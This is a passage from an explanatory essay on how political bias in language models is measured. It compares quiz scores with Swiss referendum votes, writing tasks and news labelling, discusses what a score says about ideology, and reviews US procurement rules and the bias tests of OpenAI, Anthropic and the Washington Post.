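The answers also don't show whether retraining or new instructions caused the shift, since either could have produced them. Telling the two apart would require giving both quizzes to an older and a newer Grok model, each with the old system prompt, the new one and none at all. Retraining would be the better explanation if the newer model scored further right under all three conditions. New instructions would be the better explanation if the scores changed with the system prompt regardless of the model.

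## Whether quiz scores predict what models do in other tasks

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a political quiz, so a score matters mainly if it helps predict how the model handles other requests. Scores might predict which way models lean as a group. If nearly all models score left of centre on quizzes, they may also lean left when they vote on real proposals or write essays. Scores might also predict differences between models, so that the one furthest to the left on a quiz writes the most left-leaning essays. They could predict the group's lean without predicting these differences.

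### Swiss policy questions and Swiss referendums

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, independent researcher Joel Barmettler compared models' answers to a questionnaire with their votes on real proposals. The questionnaire was the 75-question version of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, for the 2023 election to the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. One question asks whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", scored as 100, 75, 25 and 0.

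Barmettler put the questions to 72 models and kept 66, mostly by excluding those that refused more than a quarter of them. After dropping eight questions about dividing up a budget, he compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council from the six main parties:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" and a party's position is "yes", the difference is 25 points and the agreement is 94%. If the party's position is "rather no", the difference is 50 points and the agreement is 75%.

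The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the Swiss People's Party, which is furthest to the right. To measure this, Barmettler ordered the parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between each party's place in that order and the model's agreement with that party. A correlation of -1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means that it rises with every step. The eight leading models that also completed the referendum test averaged -0.77 on Smartvote.

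For the referendums, the models voted on 48 federal proposals that Swiss citizens had decided between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, each prompt contained the short German summary from the government's official booklet, and the model could answer only yes or no. Agreement with a party was the share of proposals on which the model's answer matched the party's official recommendation. The average correlation was now +0.34.

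A model can have a positive correlation while agreeing most with a party in the middle, so a positive figure doesn't mean that the models had become right-wing. Suppose a model agrees most with the Centre party, followed in order by the free-market FDP, the Green Liberals, the People's Party, the Greens and the Social Democrats. Its correlation is +0.6. Five of the eight real models also agreed most with the Centre, while Claude still agreed most with the Green Liberals. On Smartvote, the models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre, but on the referendums it was 22 points lower. All eight correlations moved in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models.

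A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict how its votes compared with the other models' votes. Barmettler correlated the eight models' positions on the questionnaire with how much more often they voted with the Social Democrats than with the People's Party. The correlation was -0.25 (p = 0.55).

Eight models are too few to show whether quiz scores predict what models do in other tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of -0.25 runs from roughly -0.8 to +0.55, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The models also differed very little on Smartvote, where the 66 models varied less on the left-right dimension than the members of parliament did within four of the six parties. When scores are that close, small errors can change which model ranks further left. The shift of the whole group is therefore much better evidence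 than the lack of correlation between models.

### Other differences between the two tests

The referendum test also changed the number of answers, the supporting text and the issues, and the models could have known the results of past votes.

Reducing the answer options from four to two can reverse the direction of the left-right pattern, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower agreement overall. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to three questions. A left-wing party answers "rather yes", "rather no" and "rather no", and a right-wing party answers "yes", "yes" and "no". On the four-answer scale, the model agrees more with the left-wing party, by 83% to 77%. If "rather yes" counts as "yes" and "rather no" as "no", the model agrees with the left-wing party on one question and the right-wing party on two.

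Still, the scale probably did not cause this shift. Barmettler notes that squaring the differences favours parties whose members give moderate answers, so Smartvote gave centrist parties an advantage that they lost in the referendum test. The models' answers still moved towards those parties. The scale could have affected the size of the change, a 37-point drop in agreement with the Social Democrats and a 6-point drop with the FDP. A model that would have answered "rather yes" might also vote no when it has only two choices. Barmettler accepts that the study cannot fully separate the effects of the scale from a real change in behaviour. Giving the same models Smartvote with only two answers would help separate them.

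The supporting text is a less likely cause. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the short referendum summaries did not. But models gave the same answer on 81% to 96% of votes across the short summary and two longer versions of the booklet, one of which contained both sides' arguments. Grok was a partial exception because its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text, but that change came from only seven votes.

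These details also weaken one of Barmettler's explanations, that models support progressive principles until they see concrete trade-offs and counterarguments. The models had already seen counterarguments on Smartvote, and a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is a concrete policy. A simpler possibility is that the two tests cover different issues. The Belgian simulation described earlier showed how much the choice of statements alone can change which party a person matches, and nobody chose the 48 referendums to match Smartvote's questions.

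Memory of past results is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters 97.9% of the time, and its training data may have included news reports of the results. Barmettler considers this the most serious problem for that figure. He argues that it cannot explain the shift to the centre, because knowing the result does not determine which party's recommendation a vote will match. But a model that always repeated the result would match each party's recommendation as often as that party was on the winning side. If centrist parties win more often than those at either end, which seems likely, memory alone would make the model look centrist.

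To check whether models remembered the results, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release. Cohere's Command A matched the result on 80% of earlier votes and 75% of later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick on 75% and 62.5%. Each model had only eight later votes, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Comparing answers across languages is more informative, because a model that remembers a result should vote the same way in every language. Llama and Mistral often did not. GPT-5.4 nearly always did, so memory remains a plausible explanation for its votes.

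### Votes in four languages and votes against change

Swiss booklets exist in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, so Barmettler could repeat each vote with official texts instead of machine translations. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, excluding refusals, and how often it voted yes in each language.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
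|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

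Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh, so its 82% in that language covers only the questions it answered. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the figure to about 48%, still far above its 17% in German. The differences between languages did not match the voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, so they may come from how well a model handles each language rather than from the politics of the people who speak it.

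In German, Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%. Their votes depended little on whether a proposal was progressive or conservative. Grok rejected 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Barmettler interprets this as a reluctance to change things rather than a political lean.

Such reluctance can still look political when a researcher compares the votes with party recommendations. Suppose a left-wing party recommends yes on 30 of the 48 proposals and a right-wing party on 18. A model that always votes no will match the left-wing party on 18 votes and the right-wing party on 30. Barmettler writes that left-wing parties in Switzerland do recommend change more often. This could explain the shift for Grok and Mistral, but the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65% of proposals in German, and their correlations shifted too.

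A test using motions from other parliaments gave a different result. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, models voted on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and came out left-leaning or centrist. The researchers gave them only the part of each motion that proposes an action, to keep persuasive language out of the prompt. So real proposals and yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to make a left lean disappear.

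The comparison with Switzerland is loose, because most of the models were small and old, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and they did not also take a quiz. Their lean was also mild in places. On the Dutch motions, the models scored between about 4 and 6 on an economic scale from 0 to 10, after the researchers used experts' ratings of the parties to convert votes into positions.

### Labelling the politics of news articles

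After the three quizzes, Sakhawat and colleagues had the same 26 models read the headline and opening of 1,063 news articles and rate each one from -3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines the assessments of three media-monitoring organisations.

On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than their labels. A left-leaning model that treated its own position as the centre would make the opposite error, placing articles too far right. The models made larger errors on far-right articles (1.88 points on average) than on far-left ones (1.31).

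The researchers then used linear regression to test whether quiz scores predicted three kinds of error. The coefficient in the table is the expected change in the error for each additional point on the quiz.

| Quiz score | Error | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SapplyValues, progressive | Extra error on far-right articles compared with far-left ones | -0.153 | 0.066 |
| 8Values, economic equality | Average shift left or right on centrist articles | +0.008 | 0.244 |
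| 8Values, social progress | Average shift left or right on centrist articles | -0.002 | 0.790 |
| Political Compass, economic | Size of errors on all right-leaning articles | +0.006 | 0.855 |

None of the coefficients is statistically significant. Sakhawat and colleagues fairly conclude that there is no evidence that quiz scores translate into bias on this task. Their claim that the results support a "decoupling" of the two goes beyond this evidence, because a study of 26 models can easily miss a moderate relationship. The true correlation would have to be at least about 0.53 for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

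The SapplyValues result has a p-value of 0.066, which with 26 models corresponds to a correlation of about -0.37 (95% confidence interval -0.66 to +0.02). The estimated effect is sizable. A model three points more progressive than another would have 0.46 points less extra error on far-right articles, compared with an average extra error of 0.58. If the effect is real, more progressive models are more even-handed between the two extremes, which is the opposite of what a critic of their politics might expect.

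The measure of error on far-left articles is also weak, because it rests on 78 ratings of just three articles, each rated by 26 models. Ground News gives every article from an outlet the same label, so a model that rates a balanced report in a right-wing newspaper as balanced is marked wrong. This noise makes a real relationship harder to find. All 26 models scored on the economic left of the Political Compass, so the experiment cannot show how a right-wing model would label the news.

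The regression on the Political Compass score uses only the size of the labelling errors, so it cannot distinguish a model that rates conservative articles as too extreme from one that rates them as too moderate. Across the 26 models, the published averages give a correlation of only 0.02 between the economic score on the Compass and the average direction of the errors. Grok 4, the closest to the economic centre, placed articles 0.38 points too far left on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the furthest left, placed them 0.21 points too far left. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about -0.37 to +0.41, so a strong link is very unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

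Models that lean left on quizzes can lean right when they summarise news. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes a test in which models summarised equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. In most models' summaries, more than a third of the content was right-leaning and only 4% to 22% was centrist. The right-leaning share was 50% to 56% for Llama 3 models, although the two Llama 3 chat models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study scored about -3.7, left of centre, on the Compass's economic axis. The smaller Qwen 2.5 models' summaries leaned left. *When Bigger Isn't Better* suggests that the task may cause some of the imbalance, so a right-leaning summary does not necessarily reflect right-wing opinions.

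### Quizzes and writing in one study

Rozado's 2025 report gives the best evidence that models lean the same way in other tasks as they do on quizzes, because the same 20 chat models took quizzes and wrote at length. Rozado used the three measures of writing described earlier and also gave each model the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test ten times each. The models also wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 policy topics and 15 texts about each of 290 public figures.

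The four methods measure political position differently. The vocabulary score is the distance between a model's use of partisan phrases and congressional Democrats' use of them, minus the same distance for Republicans, so a negative score means that the model writes more like a Democrat. GPT-4o mini labeled each recommendation as left (-1), centrist (0) or right (+1), and rated the texts about public figures from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Rozado averaged these ratings separately for left-wing and right-wing figures. The quizzes used their own scoring rules.

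On average, the chat models leaned left by all four methods. One request was for ways the United States "could refine its policies" on a topic, which assumes that the government should change something. This wording could favour the side that wants more government action, but it would not explain the warmer comments about left-wing politicians.

The study provides less evidence on whether the quizzes ranked the models correctly. Rozado calculated how many standard deviations each of a model's four results was from the average model, then combined them into a single ranking. A model one standard deviation left of average on the quizzes and one right of average in its writing would get the same combined score as a model that was average on both. The ranking puts Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B and xAI's Grok closest to the centre and two versions of Gemini 1.5 furthest left. It does not show whether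 the quizzes alone would have produced the same order, and Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might change the ranking.

The six base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but mildly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that their incoherent quiz answers may have hidden this lean.

### Requests for essays, posts and speeches

Unlike Rozado, who wrote his own prompts, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) based theirs on real requests to chatbots. For *IssueBench*, they took 1.77 million opening prompts from users' conversations, kept only requests for help with writing about politics, and replaced the subject of each request with a blank. This gave them 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue. They combined the templates with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 issues to produce about 2.5 million prompts.

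The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates. They had Llama 3.1 70B sort each reply into one of six categories: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. In a check against 500 replies that people had labelled, Llama sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a positive text for a negative one.

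A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its replies to the neutral prompts fell into the same category. Every model had one on at least 70% of the issues, but a default stance could be neutral. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 issues, and on 69 of them it was neutral. Some of its other default stances involved little controversy, such as writing negatively about domestic violence.

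To find out whether the positive and negative stances were left-wing or right-wing, Röttger and colleagues also compared the texts with the opinions of US voters on 20 of the issues. All eight models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Most quizzes had placed models on the same side, so this again supports the general direction of the quiz results.

### How the request can supply the stance

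The phrase that fills a template's blank can suggest an opinion even when the researcher means it to be neutral. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tests how much this matters by comparing templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real ones as examples. The prompts covered three policy issues and three international conflicts, and asked for writing help, information or the model's opinion. People ranked Claude's prompts as almost exactly as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts as less realistic.

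GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 then replied to both sets of prompts. Three language models from different countries rated each reply on a five-point scale from -2 to +2, and the majority rating was used. An average of zero means no lean. The table gives GPT-5.4 mini's scores for prompts meant to be neutral, first for the templated prompts and then for Claude's.

| Topic | Negative scores favour | Information | Opinion | Writing |
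|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Urgent action | -1.63, -0.39 | -1.03, -0.30 | -1.56, -0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia | +0.79, +0.06 | +1.16, +0.26 | +1.36, +0.02 |
| Immigration | More immigration | 0.00, -0.02 | -0.09, -0.02 | -0.46, 0.00 |

Across the neutral conditions, the average lean was 0.48 points with the templated prompts and 0.07 with Claude's prompts. Chalkidis attributes most of the difference to the phrases that filled the templates' blanks. The phrase for climate change mentioned "the appropriate policy response", which seems to imply that the problem is serious. The phrase for the war mentioned a Russian invasion, which GPT-5.4 mini seems to have interpreted as a hint that the invasion was unjustified.

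This shows that a prompt can create a lean that a researcher might attribute to the model, but it does not show how much of the lean in *IssueBench* arose this way. Chalkidis wrote new phrases for this experiment, whereas the neutral prompts in *IssueBench* may name just a subject, such as capitalism. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the two methods, so the choice of prompt had little effect on the other four topics. Claude's prompts could also bias the replies towards neutrality if some of them are worded to elicit both sides. There were too few real prompts to show which set gives the more accurate result.

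### Swedish election issues

The 2026 Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 77 *IssueBench* templates with 107 policy proposals, most of them from voting advice applications. Each proposal appeared in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. Six models each received 24,717 prompts in Swedish, 148,302 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the replies into the six *IssueBench* categories, but the researchers had not yet completed a planned check by human readers.

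For the neutral prompts, the researchers scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to -2 (only arguments against), averaged the scores for each proposal and compared the averages with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. A party's position is +2 (completely agrees), +1 (agrees), -1 (disagrees) or -2 (completely disagrees). The last four columns show the average distance between the model and a party, so a lower number means closer positions.

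| Model | Issues with mostly one-sided support | Issues with mostly neutral texts | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates (centre-right) | Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
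| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but Grok was almost as close to the Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology summarised the result by saying that most models stayed near the middle of Swedish politics.

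That description could mislead, because the distances are weak evidence of where the models stand. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be one point from any party that agrees or disagrees with a statement, and two points from any party that completely agrees or disagrees. Its average distance from any party would therefore be between 1 and 2, as are all the distances in the study. It would also appear closest to the party with the mildest positions.

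The neutral prompts also contained the proposal. One example was a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which leaves little room to argue against it. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok wrote in favour of a third legal gender and almost as strongly in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79 on average), although the two proposals are politically opposed. This pattern resembles acquiescence on a quiz, and it can place a model in the political centre even if its views are not moderate.

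Grok's results are harder to explain this way. It opposed a third legal gender and scored +1.92 on repealing the act, so it took the conservative side on both a progressive proposal and a conservative one. The six models' scores had the widest range on a proposal to require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. Grok scored +1.22 on it, while the other five averaged -0.03.

A quiz from a few months earlier would have predicted these differences poorly. In the May 2026 test by Bućan and colleagues, Grok 4.3 was slightly right of centre on economics but on the progressive side of the social axis. Someone who knew only those scores would have expected it to stand out on taxes and welfare, but in its Swedish texts it stood out mainly on migration, crime and gender. The two results do not strictly conflict, since a model can be left of a quiz's centre on social questions and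 still be more conservative than its rivals on particular ones.

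## What a quiz result allows one to say about a model's ideology

Political scientists use "ideology" to mean a set of attitudes that are connected to one another and fairly stable. Philip Converse set out the first condition in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. If attitudes are connected, knowing a person's opinion on taxes helps predict their opinion on welfare. Converse found that most Americans' opinions were only loosely connected.

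Many of their opinions were also unstable. Converse compared the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart would have agreed less. He concluded that a minority had a firm opinion and most of the others answered more or less at random.

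People's political labels can also conflict with their opinions. Christopher Ellis and James Stimson showed in *Ideology in America* (2012) that more Americans call themselves conservative than liberal, while majorities favour liberal policies such as more spending on education. Many people who call themselves conservative also favour liberal policies.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued in 2008 that much of the instability comes from the questions. An answer to a single survey item reflects misreadings and passing moods as well as the person's opinion. When they averaged many items on the same subject, people's positions became much steadier over time. A standard formula describes the effect:

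correlation between averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two single items, and k is the number of items in each average. If r is 0.2, two averages of ten items correlate at 0.71, and two averages of forty items correlate at 0.91.

### Which parts of the idea fit a model

Averaging works for models too, because their answers also contain noise from wording and the random choice of tokens. The idea of connected attitudes partly applies to models. Training a model on one subject usually shifts its answers on others, but its answers can still favor a mix of left-wing and right-wing policies, as voters' answers do.

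Stability is harder to transfer from people to models. Converse's respondents had two years between interviews to change their minds. A researcher who gives a model the same quiz ten times in one afternoon is testing an unchanged network, so steady scores only show that chance has little effect. The closest equivalent to a second interview is a test of the next version, which is a different network and may have different instructions. A claim that a model's politics are stable therefore has to specify a version and its instructions.

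A model's description of itself is much weaker evidence of its ideology than a person's. When Gemini refused the quizzes in the Brookings test, its replies stated that, as an AI, it had no political beliefs. Developers can train such a disclaimer separately from the answers on policy, so it is no evidence that those answers are balanced. This limits the comparison between a left-leaning model that gives the disclaimer and Ellis and Stimson's self-described conservatives with liberal opinions. A lean in the answers does not prove the disclaimer false either, because a model can favour some answers without holding beliefs as a person does.

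### Three readings of a score

The simplest reading treats each quiz as a noisy estimate of a general lean and averages as many as possible. This follows the logic of Ansolabehere and his colleagues, and it is why Rozado used eleven quizzes. Its weakness is that averaging removes only the errors that differ between tests:

error variance = shared variance + separate variance / number of tests

Suppose the error shared by all the tests has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error specific to each test has a standard deviation of 2 points. The typical error is then 2.2 points for one test, 1.2 for the average of ten and 1.0 for the average of a hundred. If the shared error comes from the fixed list of answers, adding one free-text task could be more useful than adding ninety quizzes. An average also hides differences between issues, such as Grok's contrasting answers on the economy and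 abortion in 2025.

Törnberg and Schimmel describe a model's political bias as "a response profile" rather than a single position, and say researchers must map it across realistic users. They argue that one sentence about the user can move a model's answers from one side of the political centre to the other, so a score from one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond to other users.

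A model can have a general lean even when its quiz results vary widely with who is asking. In one experiment, GPT-5 averaged -1.07 on the simplified Political Compass scale when the prompt did not describe the asker, and +0.47 when it described the asker as a conservative Republican. If these were the only two kinds of prompt, 69% of users would have to introduce themselves as conservative Republicans for the overall average to reach zero. Few conversations begin that way, so the average would stay negative.

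However, a profile that covers six kinds of asker, three languages and two answer formats, with ten runs of a 62-item quiz for each combination, takes 22,320 prompts per model. Researchers outside the companies also don't know how common each kind of asker is, so they can't easily tell which parts of the profile matter most.

A local claim covers a single use of a model. A library that wants a chatbot to summarise ballot measures can test those summaries directly and ignore the Political Compass. This avoids inferring the chatbot's behaviour from quiz answers, which can be a poor guide, since models that agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss questionnaire voted closer to the centre on real referendums. However, the result doesn't apply to the model's essays or advice, and the library has to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

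Averaged quiz results are enough to support the claim that most chat models lean left on economics. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job needs to test it on that job. If its users will differ in politics or language, they also need a profile of how its answers vary with those differences.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order restricting which language models federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

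A quiz score is poor evidence of whether a model meets these conditions. It cannot show whether the developer intended the model to lean politically. The order also allows prompted judgements, and a researcher who tells a model to pick an answer has arguably prompted one. The order's examples concern other behaviour, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

The order also has its own reference point for neutrality. Its description of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that brought up systemic racism could therefore not count as neutral under the order even if it scored exactly zero on the Political Compass.

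The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a December 2025 memo. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells them to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The memo does not require a particular test or set a passing score. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

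One of its footnotes supports the local reading. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, Vought expects truthfulness to matter more than ideological neutrality.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, changed its contract clause repeatedly in 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

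| Version | What the contractor must do | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the model follows the order's principles | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogma, with DEI as an example |
| June draft | Ensure that it follows them | The same ban, without the example |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective on factual questions | Ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" removed |

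The final clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause still lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". It also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases biased output. A quiz alone would be a bad way to detect such a change, because training a model on non-political text can also change its score.

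The Pentagon has kept closer to the order's language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that an October 20 memo makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates, which purchasing staff can adapt to the context and risk of each purchase. This flexibility again points towards testing a model for its intended job.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

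OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics to resemble what users ask, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. It graded the replies for five faults. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Tests Political Bias In ChatGPT*, these include dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, and covering only one side. The fifth is refusing to engage without good reason.

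These grades measure how much bias a reply contains, not whether it leans left or right. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, which supports a claim of improvement on OpenAI's own scale but not a claim about GPT-5's political position. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also found that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap was smaller in GPT-5. This could happen if the model tends to amplify liberal users' opinions, so a profile of its behavior across prompts describes the result better than a single position does.

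OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how many conversations are political. If 1% of replies concern politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias, and if only 0.1% do, up to 10% could.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested for equal treatment, using thousands of prompts in pairs that make the same request from opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democratic approach to health care, and its partner for one defending the Republican approach. A language model then judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and helpful.

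According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

A model's even-handedness is different from its position on a quiz. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were about six points apart on the Political Compass's economic axis in tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, but they are only one percentage point apart on even-handedness. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the left-wing answer whenever a researcher makes it choose.

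A model can be even-handed without presenting both sides in each reply, because two equally one-sided essays can still count as an even-handed pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its replies, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.1.

The choice of grader also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main test, which included its own replies, and Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

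Brookings knows of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for not making clear how they developed their tests, whether a developer could game them and whether anyone outside has audited them. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which did not provide a way to reproduce its results, than to Anthropic, which released its evaluation as open source. Brookings also asks whether the companies measure the same kind of bias. They do not, because OpenAI grades faults in single replies and Anthropic compares pairs of replies. Their results describe models from 2025, and both companies have released newer ones since.

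### The Washington Post test of June 2026

The Washington Post instead measured the shares of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Schaul, who reported the test, put questions from *Measuring Perceived Slant* to six models without personalisation, and a reporter scored the answers by hand. The newspaper also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model score the repeats. That model matched the reporter's labels in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

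The published percentages correspond to 30 questions, so GPT-5.5's 80% is 24 answers. The questions were not a random sample of political questions, and some concerned positions that few people in either party hold. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 61% to 92%.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not reproduce the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude in this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

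*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* supports Anthropic's objection but not OpenAI's. Using the newspaper's prompt, it found results for GPT-5.5 similar to the published ones. With the same prompt, 38% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, close to the newspaper's 43%. That share fell to 17% without the word limit and 9% without any of the newspaper's instructions. It fell to zero when the test also excluded questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

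The word limit mattered, and another instruction may have too. The prompt told models not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, but the comparisons behind that explanation were within the margin of error.

GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than Claude under every version of the prompt, so the comparison between the two models is much more reliable than either model's percentage.

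Counting the arguments in an answer can also miss a political lean. One reader of the essay imagines a model that always mentions both sides and then recommends the left-wing policy. The newspaper's method would rate all its answers as balanced. When language models rescored GPT-5.5's answers more strictly, 73% of the answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious attention.

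The Post's result therefore supports the narrow claim that, when limited to 30 words, most of these models often gave only the left-leaning side of US political questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder. By August, the Houston radio station KTRH had generalized the finding. *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), published by the station, states that AI has a left-wing bias and calls this "a fact, not an opinion", but leaves out the word limit and Gemini's results.

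### Rewriting "model X is liberal"

Suppose a researcher gives the Political Compass Test to an imaginary model X, which scores -3.1 on the economic axis. The researcher should not report that "model X is liberal", because "liberal" means left of centre in the United States but often refers to free-market parties in Europe. The report should instead describe the model as "economically left of the quiz's zero", which has only one meaning.

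The researcher ran the quiz ten times in English, each time with a different opening line, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This includes variation from both chance and mild rewording, but not from changing the language or who is asking.

The model also declined two of the 18 economic items in every run, and the researcher gave each of them the average value of its four possible answers. On a typical economic item, either extreme answer is about 0.55 points from that average. Real answers to both items could therefore have moved the score by up to about 1.1 points in either direction, to between -4.2 and -2.0, which would still put Model X on the left. If it had scored -0.8, the two missing answers could have decided which side it was on.

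The rewritten claim, with these invented figures, is:

> On 12 November 2026, version 2.1 of model X averaged -3.1 on the economic axis of the English Political Compass Test, where zero means that left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. The standard deviation was 0.4 over ten runs with different opening lines. There was no system prompt. Each prompt told the model to choose one of the four answers and gave no information about the user. The model declined two of the 18 economic items, and answering them could have put its average anywhere from about -4.2 to -2.0.

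A researcher would need results from other kinds of test to call model X left-leaning in general, and would need to read some of its essays to make a claim about them. A headline has no room for most details of the test, but "Model X scores left of centre on an economic quiz" is short enough and accurate.
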